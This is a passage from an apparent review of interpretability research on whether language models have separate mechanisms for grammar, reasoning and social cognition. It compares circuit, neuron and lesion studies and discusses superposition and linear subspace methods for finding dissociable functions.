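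Subject-verb agreement improved too, but only in sentences where a distracting phrase separates the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track structural relations between words in general, not just those between fillers and gaps. Similarly, the LSTM needed units 776 and 988 only when other words came between the subject and the verb. For agreement at least, the words in between seem to matter in both networks, as well as the rule itself. If so, comparing sets of units rule by rule could miss part of the organisation, because a network may use two mechanisms for one rule and use the long-distance one for another rule as well.

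### Why the results differ

Counts of shared units set agreement apart from other phenomena, while the causal studies find a shared mechanism in filler-gap sentences too. The test sentences may explain part of this difference. BLiMP includes pairs with a gap ("The man knows who the teacher liked" against the same sentence with "that") and pairs without one ("The man knows that the teacher liked her" against the same sentence with "who"). A unit that is strongly active whenever a sentence contains a filler would respond more to the grammatical sentence in the first pair and more to the ungrammatical one in the second. Ranking units from the highest $t$ to the lowest would put it at the top for one phenomenon and at the bottom for the other, so the two sets would not share it, although it tracks the filler in both.

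Kumon and Yanaka compare two sentence beginnings that call for different continuations, so they are searching for parts that carry the filler forward. The BLiMP contrast picks out parts that respond differently once a rule is broken. A wrong ending on a verb, noun or pronoun may produce a similar response whichever agreement rule it breaks, while the violations in other categories have less in common. Agreement would then look like a special category even if the mechanisms for producing correct sentences were divided up differently.

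How much overlap a search finds also depends on the kind of part it looks for. An attention head in Pythia 1B can write to all 2,048 coordinates of the residual stream, and what it writes depends on what it reads. The same head could carry "who" to the verb in a question and "the man" to the verb in a cleft, but change different coordinates most strongly in each. A search over heads would then find complete overlap, while a search over units would find very little. Li and Subramani found that whole components often overlap even between unrelated tasks, but that can't easily explain a result in which three heads recur and the capital-city control gives a different pattern.

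Kumon and Yanaka object to both of the other methods. They class the work of Kryvosheieva and colleagues as probing that doesn't verify any causal effect on behaviour. This complaint is unfair about the sets themselves, which Kryvosheieva and colleagues did ablate, but reasonable about the overlap between them.

They support their objection to learned directions with an experiment. They trained directions on sentences from one template and tested them on sentences with a new template and entirely new words. The effect of the learned directions dropped, whereas patching whole activations gave consistent results on both sets. Boguraev and colleagues took their training and test sentences from closely matched templates, so shared vocabulary may account for some of the transfer they measured. The weaker transfer between "who" and "what" also suggests this. Shared vocabulary probably doesn't account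 for all of the transfer, because their controls had similar templates but transferred much less, and because patching heads, which involves no training, leads to the same conclusion about filler-gap sentences.

The results fall between a single set of parts for all grammar and a separate set for each rule. Agreement sentences share some parts with one another, as do filler-gap sentences, while polarity items have so far shown little sharing. However, amplifying the three filler-gap heads helped with rules from several families. The size of the families is uncertain because nobody has used the same method on all of them. One way to do so would be to run the t-test localiser on Kumon and Yanaka's sentences in Pythia 1B, comparing "who" with "that" at the verb. If the seven constructions shared many units, the choice of sentences would explain most of the disagreement. If they shared few, the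 three heads would have to be writing the same information into different coordinates, and comparing lists of units would be the wrong way to find it.

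## Worked case: language and reasoning

Any parts of a model that different rules of grammar share might also be involved in arithmetic or recalling facts. People can lose grammar without losing arithmetic. Kisako and colleagues cite a 2005 study of patients who had lost most of their grammar but could still work out nested arithmetic expressions.

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues used such evidence to distinguish formal from functional linguistic competence. Formal competence is the ability to get the form of language right, which covers word endings, word order, agreement and the meanings of words. Functional competence is what people need to do things with language. It includes reasoning, knowledge of the world, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people believe. In the brain, the language network supports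 formal competence, while functional competence depends largely on other networks.

Mahowald and colleagues found that the language models of the time were much better at the formal side, and suggested that models might do better on the functional side if the two were as separate as they are in the brain. According to Hanna and colleagues, if the two are mixed together in current models, there is a case for new architectures or training methods that separate them, but if they are already separate and the models still reason badly, separation is not enough. The gap has since narrowed. The six models that Han and colleagues tested scored between 81% and 85% on average in language and in three kinds of reasoning.

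The hypothesis predicts that formal tasks share many of a model's parts with one another and few with functional tasks. Functional tasks need not share parts among themselves, because the brain spreads them over several networks.

### Localisers for reasoning and other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed two more localisers from neuroscience. One is for the multiple demand network, a group of brain regions that respond more to hard problems than to easy ones, whatever the subject. For this localiser, they gave the models hard and easy arithmetic problems written in words. The other is for the theory of mind network, which responds when people think about what somebody else believes. For this one, they compared ten stories about a character with a false belief to ten about a photograph, map or sign that shows an outdated scene. Both kinds of story involve a mismatch with reality, but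 only the false-belief stories involve a mind. They averaged each unit's activations over all the tokens and kept the top 1% of units.

They then zeroed these units in ten instruction-tuned models. The reasoning test had 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty. If the selected units formed a network for demanding problems, zeroing them should do more damage as the questions get harder. This happened in three of the ten models: Llama-2-13B-Chat, Gemma-1.1-7B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct. The theory of mind test used 620 short stories in which one character moves an object and another either sees this or misses it. Zeroing the selected units had a specific effect in four of the ten models, including Mistral-7B-Instruct.

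The failures are weak evidence against reasoning modules. A model that is already close to guessing on the hardest questions can't lose much accuracy on them, whichever units are removed. The ranking of units is also noisy because it relies on ten stories per condition. The successes are weak evidence for reasoning modules, because a few of the ten models may show the expected pattern by chance, and AlKhamissi and colleagues selected the successful models by their results. They also used a single benchmark for each ability and tested no model above 13 billion parameters.

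The language units gave a more consistent result. They responded more to sentences than to arithmetic equations or computer code, as the brain's language areas do. But a weaker response to equations doesn't show that the model can calculate without these units.

### Shared parts and shared abilities

Hanna and colleagues tested the hypothesis with circuits. They chose five formal and five functional tasks. An arrow in the table marks the expected answer.

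| Formal task | Example | Functional task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet → are | Names | Alice gave a bottle of water to → Bob |
| Gendered pronouns | Maria said that → she | Entity tracking | Box F contains the → apple |
| Polarity items | The customer that the managers liked has → never | Coloured objects | What color is the textbook? → orange |
| Word categories | Roses are a type of → flower | Later years | From the year 1842 to the year 18 → 43 or above |
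| Invented plurals | There was one trult. Now there are two → trults | Capitals | France, whose capital, → Paris |

The boundary between the columns is debatable. For example, knowing that roses are flowers counts as word meaning, and so as formal, while knowing the capital of France counts as world knowledge. For each task, Hanna and colleagues used 500 examples to find an 85%-faithful circuit in each of five models, which had between 2 and 8 billion parameters and no instruction training. They left out social reasoning because models of this size were too poor at it.

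The median Jaccard index was 0.15 between circuits for two different formal tasks, 0.11 for two functional tasks, and 0.11 for a formal task and a functional one. The low overlap between formal and functional tasks fits the hypothesis, but the overlap among formal tasks was barely higher, which does not fit it.

The highest overlaps were between closely similar tasks. Naming a country's capital and naming the country of a capital had an index of 0.43. The tasks with names, boxes and coloured objects averaged 0.27 among themselves. Hanna and colleagues suggest that all three require the model to keep track of a situation. These tasks also require the model to pick out a word from the prompt and repeat it, which could explain the overlap equally well.

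Much of the overlap between the circuits was not specific to any task. Nearly all the edges shared by every circuit ran from one MLP block to another, at every depth of the model. Excluding these shared edges cut the circuits to half their size or less, but the overall median index fell only from 0.11 to 0.10.

The functional tasks are all posed in words, so formal and functional circuits might overlap only because the model has to read the question. To check this, Hanna and colleagues added two tasks that contain no sentences. In one, Llama-3 8B completed sums such as "25 + 3 =". In the other, the models repeated the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks had an average index of 0.09 with the formal ones, close to the earlier figure, so reading sentences is unlikely to be the main source of the overlap. The circuit for sums didn't overlap especially strongly with the circuit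 for later years, although both tasks involve reasoning about numbers.

The division was clearer when they ran each task's circuit on the other tasks. Median cross-task faithfulness was 0.11 among formal tasks and 0.14 among functional ones, but between the two groups it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they clustered the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. They repeated the analysis with whole components and with the separate coordinates that components write. In both cases, cross-task faithfulness separated the groups more clearly than before, but overlap still did not.

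Hanna and colleagues conclude in the June 2026 *Computational Linguistics* version that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task strictly needs all of them. In the preprint, they wrote only that such mechanisms may exist. The preprint's wording fits the edge results better, because one formal task's circuit typically recovers only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task (median 0.11). The clustering shows that formal tasks have similar profiles, but they could have similar profiles and still share very little. Some of the functional circuits are also doubtful because the models did poorly on the tasks. OLMo 7B, for instance, answered only 42% of the entity-tracking questions correctly.

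### Calculation in digits and in words

The ten tasks differ in wording, kind of answer and the ability they require, so any of these could explain why a circuit fails to transfer. Kisako and colleagues varied these factors more systematically by using the same arithmetic expressions in two tasks, one that asked models to calculate them and one that asked models to convert them between digits and words. They added tasks on agreement, word categories and sentence structure, and compared edge circuits in five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

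The table gives some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, using the top 2.5% of edges for each circuit. The diagonal shows each circuit's score on its own task.

| Circuit | Calculate, digits | Calculate, words | Spell out | Parse a sentence | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate, digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Calculate, words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
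| Spell out | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Parse a sentence | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

The two calculation circuits are practically interchangeable. The circuit for problems written in digits scores 0.53 on problems written in words, compared with 0.57 for the circuit found on those problems. The digit circuit does much worse at spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", although that task uses the same expressions. Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits depend on the ability a task requires rather than its vocabulary.

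The scores in the other direction are less clear-cut. The spelling circuit recovers 0.48 on calculation, 80% of what the calculation circuit itself achieves. Kisako and colleagues attribute this to fixing the size of each circuit at the top 2.5% of edges. Spelling needs fewer, so its circuit has room for edges that happen to help with calculation. When they instead used the smallest circuits that reached 85% faithfulness, the spelling circuits transferred less well, as this explanation predicts.

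Agreement and arithmetic are also separate in only one direction. The calculation circuits recover nothing of verb agreement, but the agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on calculation, or 40% of what the calculation circuit achieves. The two smaller Qwen3 models show the same asymmetry, while in Gemma-2-2B neither circuit helps with the other task. The agreement circuit might recover this much without being able to calculate, because passing on some information about the numbers in the clean prompt could be enough to shift the logit difference. Checking how often the circuit gives the right answer would show whether it can calculate.

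The sentence-structure task was meant to give language and arithmetic the best chance of sharing a circuit. Linguists have long pointed out that both have nested structure, and some experiments suggest that processing one can affect how people process the other. The model had to name the head word of the lowest constituent in a sentence ("students" in "many students study") and the first term to calculate in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5". In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions and the circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.57 and 0.69 for the tasks' own circuits.

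Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may not calculate by parsing an expression step by step, in which case there would be no arithmetic parser for language to share. Another explanation is that the sentence task doesn't measure parsing. It asks a question about grammar in technical terms, and a model could process sentence structure well without being able to answer it. The circuit for that question recovers nothing on verb agreement, which does depend on sentence structure, but reaches 0.47 on spelling out expressions, so it has more in common with converting notation than with agreement. The linguistic tasks therefore don't form a single group in this study, just as the formal tasks didn't when Hanna and colleagues compared edges.

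### Four domains in larger models

Han and colleagues divided the functional side into three domains, each corresponding to a separate brain network. Of their 46 tasks, 8 test language, 20 test formal reasoning, 9 test physical reasoning (such as whether a rubber duck floats) and 9 test social reasoning (such as how Ali feels after winning a competition). They kept only problems where the model answered both the original and the altered version correctly.

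The top-0.1% neuron sets had an average Jaccard index of 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Counterfactual ablation of one task's neurons lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. The pattern held in all six models.

| Domain ablated | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss on tasks in the domain | Loss on other tasks |
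|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The headline loss of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, whose 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 ordered pairs within domains. If the four domains count equally, the average loss is 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning. The difference between losses on social tasks and losses on other tasks was not statistically significant (p = 0.074), nor was the difference between the effects of social and non-social neurons on social tasks (p = 0.146).

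The kind of ablation also matters. In Qwen2.5-32B, inserting values from the altered problem into neurons for formal reasoning lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.9 points, but setting the same neurons to their average lowered it by only 8.0. For physical reasoning, the loss fell from 14.9 points to 1.8. All the within-domain losses were still larger than the losses in other domains, so the neurons were still selective. But the model keeps most of its accuracy when these neurons carry no information about the problem, so it is more accurate to say that they can push the model towards a wrong answer than that the model needs them.

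Han and colleagues also show both kinds of damage in an example of free text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature, and zeroed the top 5% of neurons for a domain while it answered. When they zeroed the language neurons, the model got the physics right but made errors in grammar and word formation. Zeroing the physical-reasoning neurons instead left its grammar intact, but it drew wrong conclusions. A single question can only illustrate a double dissociation, but the example is useful because the model could still understand the question after the ablation.

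That seems to conflict with AlKhamissi and colleagues' observation that a model without its language units can't do any task presented in words, but the two groups selected different parts of the model. AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted sentences with non-words, which can pick out anything the model needs for reading. Han and colleagues selected neurons that matter for agreement, polarity items, invented plurals and word categories, and a model can probably understand a question about rubber bands without most of these.

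### What the controls rule out

Neurons for tasks in the same domain might overlap because the prompts use similar words and cover similar topics. Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in four ways, from counts of shared words to SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of whole sentences. They then tried to recover the four domains from each measure. SBERT did best, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, compared with 0.78 for neuron overlap.

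They also found that two tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure of similarity they used. The estimated effect of domain was between 0.38 and 0.47 with the three simpler measures, but only 0.14 with SBERT, which compares the meanings of sentences. Similarity in meaning therefore accounts for much of the apparent effect of domain, but not all of it.

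These controls don't cover the format of the prompts. Seven of the nine physical tasks use one template, with two solved examples followed by a third case. Han and colleagues scored neurons only at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer, so their sets may contain neurons that apply a label in the style of the examples. The labels can't explain the overlap among these tasks, because each task has its own pair, such as "floats" and "sinks". The template's effect can be tested with the existing data, because three of the social tasks also use two solved examples. If those three shared many neurons with the seven physical tasks, format would be a serious problem. Format is less of a concern for arithmetic, because circuits transferred well between digits and words in the study by Kisako and colleagues.

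As a further control, Han and colleagues ran the whole analysis on GPT-2 small. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of language problems, but for only 3% to 9% of problems in the reasoning domains. Guessing would give 25%, and the model scored lower because it tended to give the same answer to both versions. Its neurons showed a weaker division into domains, and most of that division disappeared when the language tasks were left out. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular pattern depends on the model being able to solve the tasks, and is not a property of the data or the method.

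The control shows that the method doesn't find four domains in every model, but it is less informative about what causes the pattern in capable ones. If GPT-2 barely distinguishes two versions of a problem, its attribution scores are mostly noise, which would hide an overlap whether format or reasoning caused it. GPT-2 small also has only 36,864 MLP neurons, so its top 0.1% is 37 neurons, compared with at least 1,311 in the other models. Han and colleagues describe its effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but they report effect sizes of 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the others. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better control, because it would have the same number of neurons without the ability.

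### Why the verdicts differ

| Study | Part searched | Model size (parameters) | Tasks | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Residual-stream units, top 1% | Up to 13 billion | One mathematics test, one theory-of-mind test | Loss after ablation, against random units | Specialised units in 3 and 4 of 10 models |
| Hanna and colleagues | Edges, in circuits that are 85% faithful | 2 to 8 billion | 5 formal, 5 functional | Jaccard index; cross-task faithfulness | No formal network by overlap; a division by faithfulness |
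| Kisako and colleagues | Edges, top 2.5% or 5%, or 85% faithful | 1.7 to 8 billion | 10, on language and arithmetic | Jaccard index; cross-task faithfulness | Language and arithmetic largely separate |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons, top 0.1% | 24 to 123 billion | 46, in four domains | Jaccard index; cross-task ablation | Four separate domains |

The studies disagree most about overlap. Hanna and colleagues find almost as much overlap between the formal and functional groups as within them, while Han and colleagues find four times as much within domains as between them. The most likely reason is that the methods select different amounts of the model. Unlike the top 0.1% of neurons, a circuit has to be sufficient to perform its task, so it includes parts that read the input and prepare the output as well as parts that do the computation characteristic of the task.

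Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger sets, which makes it possible to check this explanation.

| Neurons selected | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

At 5%, the ratio is almost the same as the ratio between the medians Hanna and colleagues report for edges, 0.15 and 0.11. The match is partly luck, since the two studies differ in models, tasks and parts, but it shows that most of the disagreement could disappear without either group being wrong. Causal effects also become less selective as the sets grow. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 5% of a task's neurons lowered performance by 43.0 points within the domain and 16.6 outside it, while ablating the top 0.1% lowered it by 18.3 and 2.0 points.

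Even the smallest sets overlap far more between domains than chance would produce. An overlap of 3.0% means that two sets share about 6% of their members, whereas random sets of that size would share 0.1%. The domains still overlap less than the tasks within them do.

The choice of tasks probably contributes too. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks are versions of determiner-noun agreement, and nine of their twenty formal tasks are arithmetic in different notations or with more numbers. Near-copies of a task raise the overlap within a domain. Hanna and colleagues mostly chose tasks that differ from one another, and where they included a near-copy, with capitals and countries, the overlap was high. Their functional group also combines several abilities that Han and colleagues keep apart. If those abilities have separate modules, the functional tasks should overlap little, as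 Hanna and colleagues found.

Model size is another obvious possible explanation, but it has less support. In the models that Han and colleagues tested, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them shows no trend with size. It is 3.5 at 24 billion parameters, 5.9 in one of the 32-billion models, 3.5 at 70 billion and 4.3 at 123 billion. A change might still occur between 8 and 24 billion parameters, since nobody has applied the same method to models at both ends of that range. Running the 46 tasks on Llama-3 8B, once with neurons and once with edges, would separate the effects of model size, choice of tasks and type of part.

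The three circuit and neuron studies largely agree when researchers compare what the parts do instead of counting them. Circuits for formal tasks do little for functional ones, arithmetic circuits in most models recover almost no performance on grammatical agreement, and disrupting the neurons for one domain mainly harms that domain. This is fairly good evidence for a boundary around language, but there is much weaker evidence that everything inside it forms one network. That evidence comes mainly from Han and colleagues, whose language tasks were closely related. In the other two studies, some pairs of linguistic tasks share almost nothing.

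### From language models to intelligent systems

Han and colleagues draw a larger conclusion, that modularity "may be a fundamental property of intelligent systems". They argue by analogy with evolution. When unrelated species such as birds and bats evolve the same trait, biologists take this as evidence that the trait suits a problem both species faced. Nearly every human brain has the same broad division into networks, so comparing people can't show whether the division matters for intelligence. Language models are produced by a very different optimisation process, so if they develop the same division, the demands of the tasks may explain it.

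One rival explanation for modularity in the brain is that it saves energy, because fewer neurons have to fire when each job has its own small group. But a transformer does the same amount of computation however many of its neurons are active, and nothing in its training objective penalises activity. Han and colleagues propose that the pressure towards modularity comes from interference instead. To predict the next word near the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse the sentence, infer motives and work out the path of a bullet at once. If the same neurons handled all of these, the signals would get mixed up, and learning about one subject would overwrite what the model had learned about another.

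The point about energy holds if one accepts the evidence of modularity, because one system that becomes modular without an energy constraint shows that the constraint isn't necessary. The general claim is much less secure. Birds and bats evolved wings separately, but language models learn from text written by people, whose brains were already modular. Arithmetic and feelings mostly appear in different passages of that text, which could be why a model separates them. The six models are also all transformers trained on broadly similar material, so they are closer to one independent case than to six.

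Han and colleagues also did not test whether modularity improves performance. GPT-2 is both less modular and less capable than the other models, but it differs from them in too many ways to show that one causes the other. Researchers could test the interference account directly by training the same architecture on texts that mix the domains to different degrees. If interference causes the separation, models trained on passages that combine several kinds of reasoning should separate them at least as strongly as models trained on passages that each contain one kind. If the separation only reflects the training data, mixing the domains should weaken it.

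### Lesions and aphasia

The claim that models resemble the brain can also be tested within language. Aphasia, the loss of language ability through brain damage, takes several forms. People with Broca's aphasia typically speak haltingly and leave out grammatical words, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but often make little sense and have trouble understanding others. If language models were organised like the brain's language areas, damaging different parts of a model might produce the same groups of symptoms.

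Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, set parameters to zero in five models of about a billion parameters each. They scored 112,426 outputs with the Text Aphasia Battery, which identifies clinical symptoms of aphasia in text. All the symptoms they looked for appeared, but their distributions were largely unlike those in patients. Some lesions produced patterns closer to those of certain human types of aphasia than others did, but the patterns still differed in kind. Roll and colleagues infer that the syndromes depend heavily on how a system learns and processes language, and would not appear in just any damaged language system.

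That inference is reasonable, but the mismatch could have causes other than the side effects of zeroing weights. Stroke damage follows the blood supply, so some symptoms may occur together in patients because neighbouring brain areas share an artery. Damage to a model isn't constrained in this way, so a model with a division of labour similar to the brain's could still show different combinations of symptoms.

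Two other studies from the same year report a closer resemblance. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) damages experts in mixture-of-experts models and small groups of neurons in ordinary transformers. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares a damaged model that accepts images with a large group of stroke survivors at naming pictures. Different regions of the space of possible lesions were associated with different types of error, and particular lesions reproduced individual patients' complete error profiles without any training on those patients.

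These results are compatible with those of Roll and colleagues, because it is easier to find a lesion that matches a patient than to show that lesions generally produce the patterns of error seen in patients. A naming profile consists of the rates of a few types of error, so a search over many lesions may find a match even if the model is organised quite differently from the brain. A match would be more convincing if the same lesion also predicted the patient's errors on a different task.

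The picture-naming model also produced far too few formal paraphasias, in which a person says a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat". These are the most common error in some patients. The model probably produced so few because it learned words as written tokens, so it does not represent "mat" and "cat" as similar in the way a speaker does.

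## Searching for directions instead of single neurons

A search that returns a list of neurons can find a module only if the module's signals run along individual neurons. Suppose that two functions have signals $a$ and $b$, and that two neurons carry them as mixtures:

$$n_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Later layers recover $a$ as $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b$ as $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt2$. Setting $n_1$ to zero changes the recovered value of $a$ to $(a-b)/2$ and that of $b$ to $(b-a)/2$. If $a=2$ and $b=1$, the later layers get 0.5 and −0.5 instead, so the ablation damages both functions. Ablating $n_2$ also damages both.

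A researcher can instead remove the direction $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$. The state's component along this direction is exactly $a$, and subtracting it leaves $n_1 = b/\sqrt2$ and $n_2 = -b/\sqrt2$. The later layers then recover 0 for the first signal and $b$ for the second. A search over neurons would list both neurons for both functions, so the functions would appear to overlap completely, although either function can fail while the other still works.

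### Superposition

Neurons may also carry several signals because the network has more to represent than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features (properties of the input) in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the networks stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. As *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, when features outnumber neurons, they can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to several features.

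Features whose directions are not perpendicular interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so when one feature is fully active, a reading along its neighbour's direction gives 0.31 instead of 0. Rare features seldom occur together, which limits the interference, and a space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions.

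Superposition also limits what a search for directions can achieve. The two-neuron example had two signals in two dimensions, so a rotation separated them perfectly. In the pentagon example, removing one feature's direction also removes about 10% of the signal from each neighbouring feature and 65% from each of the other two. No linear map can remove one feature and spare the other four, because the removed direction is a combination of theirs. However, Saha and colleagues stress that superposition and modularity are separate questions. A function may use a group of features, and functions are separable if their groups lie in different subspaces, no matter how many neurons each feature involves.

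Neurons in an MLP block are better candidates for specialisation than coordinates of the residual stream. The MLP's activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a privileged basis. Nothing comparable acts on the residual stream. Apart from the rescaling steps, one could rotate every vector in it and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate, and the model would produce the same outputs with completely different coordinates. Outliers do settle in a few fixed coordinates, so training affects some coordinates differently, but there is no general reason for a coordinate of the residual stream to correspond to a function.

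### Three nested tests

Saha and colleagues transform a network's state $\mathbf h$ with a matrix $Q$ and divide the result into three blocks:

$$Q\mathbf h = [\,\mathbf z_A,\ \mathbf z_B,\ \mathbf z_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. In the strictest test, $Q$ is a permutation, which only reorders the neurons. The next test allows $Q$ to be any rotation. The most permissive test allows any invertible linear map whose condition number stays below a limit. The condition number is the largest factor by which the map stretches any direction, divided by the smallest.

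The third test can succeed where a rotation fails. If the state is $(a+b,\ b)$, the direction for $a$ is $(1,0)$ and the direction for $b$ is $(1,1)$. These directions are 45° apart, and a rotation preserves that angle, so it can't give $a$ and $b$ separate coordinates. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives $(a, b)$.

For recurrent networks, training adjusts $Q$ together with two linear readouts, one that has to perform task A from $\mathbf z_A$ alone and one that has to perform task B from $\mathbf z_B$ alone. The researchers then run the original network on new trials. At every time step they set one block to zero, transform the state back and let the network continue. The double dissociation index is

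$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(\min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B),\ 0\big),$$

where $s_A$ is the loss of accuracy on task A when its own block is removed and $c_A$ is the loss on A when B's block is removed.

One set of networks had to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The intact networks were right 87.2% of the time on both tasks. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The index is the smaller intended loss (31.4 points) minus the larger side effect (3.6 points), or about 0.28.

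The main experiment used networks of 256 neurons trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one task, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it has to pick the stronger of two stimuli. The table gives the index for these two tasks in networks with each of two activation functions.

| What the researchers ablate | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
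| Neurons, ranked by how much they vary in each task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Blocks found by rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Blocks found by a bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the softplus networks, 74% of neurons were specialised for one of the two tasks, and ablating neurons was enough to separate the tasks. Only 30% of neurons were specialised in the tanh networks, where even a learned permutation reached just 0.08, although the tasks were separable along other directions. Tanh, like softplus, acts on each neuron individually, so this property doesn't guarantee specialised neurons.

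In the motion and colour networks, rotations also scored close to zero, and only the linear maps worked. The index also depended on the number of directions, levelling off only when each block had 15 to 20 dimensions. The researchers used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and another for the colour. Each direction accounted for about 77% of the variance in its quantity, but removing either changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

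### Syntax and semantics in language models

Saha and colleagues also applied the three tests to syntax and semantics in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. The language experiments test whether sentences with the same structure, or the same meaning, lie close together in the transformed space. They include no ablation, although the abstract says syntax and semantics dissociate under ablation.

The researchers took 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same grammatical template but different words. For each sentence, they averaged the penultimate-layer states of all tokens. They trained $Q$ to bring paraphrases together in one block and sentences with the same template together in the other. They then tested it on 627 new sentences. To test syntax, they placed one sentence with the same template as the test sentence among 70 paraphrases and checked, in each block,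 whether it was the test sentence's nearest neighbour. To test semantics, they placed one paraphrase among sentences with the same template.

The scores below are relative advantages. The syntax score is the syntactic block's accuracy on syntax minus the semantic block's, divided by the syntactic block's accuracy. The semantics score is calculated the same way, with the blocks' roles reversed.

| Transformation | Pythia 410M, syntax | Pythia 410M, semantics | GPT-2 XL, syntax | GPT-2 XL, semantics |
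|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Bounded linear map | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These results are good evidence that information about structure and meaning can occupy different directions. They don't show that the model uses those directions separately, or at all. The regression directions in the motion and colour networks also carried information, but removing them had almost no effect. A relative score can also be high when retrieval is poor, because accuracies of 10% and 1% give the same 0.9 as 90% and 9%. The semantic result is weaker than the structural one because the semantic block may partly track vocabulary. Paraphrases often share words with the original, as the researchers acknowledge.

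The paper's discussion gives behavioural tests as the next step. In one such test, a researcher could remove the syntactic block while the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" and measure both verb agreement and performance on a task that depends on word meaning. A block learned from averages over whole sentences might not work at a single token, so the researcher would probably have to retrain it on the states at the verb.

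### When the map creates the separation

A sufficiently flexible map can itself perform the computation it is supposed to find in the network. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, unrestricted maps can align any algorithm with any neural network. In experiments, such maps scored almost perfectly on indirect object identification even with untrained, randomly initialised networks. This is possible because a random network can still preserve the information that distinguishes one input from another, and the map can compute the rest.

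Restricting the search to linear maps removes much of this freedom. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a continuing dispute over whether linear maps are too permissive or too restrictive. Small recurrent networks can store sequences non-linearly, but according to the paper, no such case was known in a pretrained large language model as of 2025.

A single linear direction can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) illustrates this with a network of three hidden neurons, where $h_1$ and $h_3$ both equal the input $x$, $h_2$ is always 0, and the output is $2h_2 + h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries the input to the output. Patching the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with an input of 3 into a run with an input of 1 adds 1 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$. The output becomes $2 + 1 = 3$, the same as for an input of 3, which wrongly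 suggests that the network uses this direction to carry the input. The output changed because the patch used the difference in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output, to change $h_2$, which is normally 0. Researchers can detect this by patching only the part of the direction that affects the output. Here that part is $h_2$, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears.

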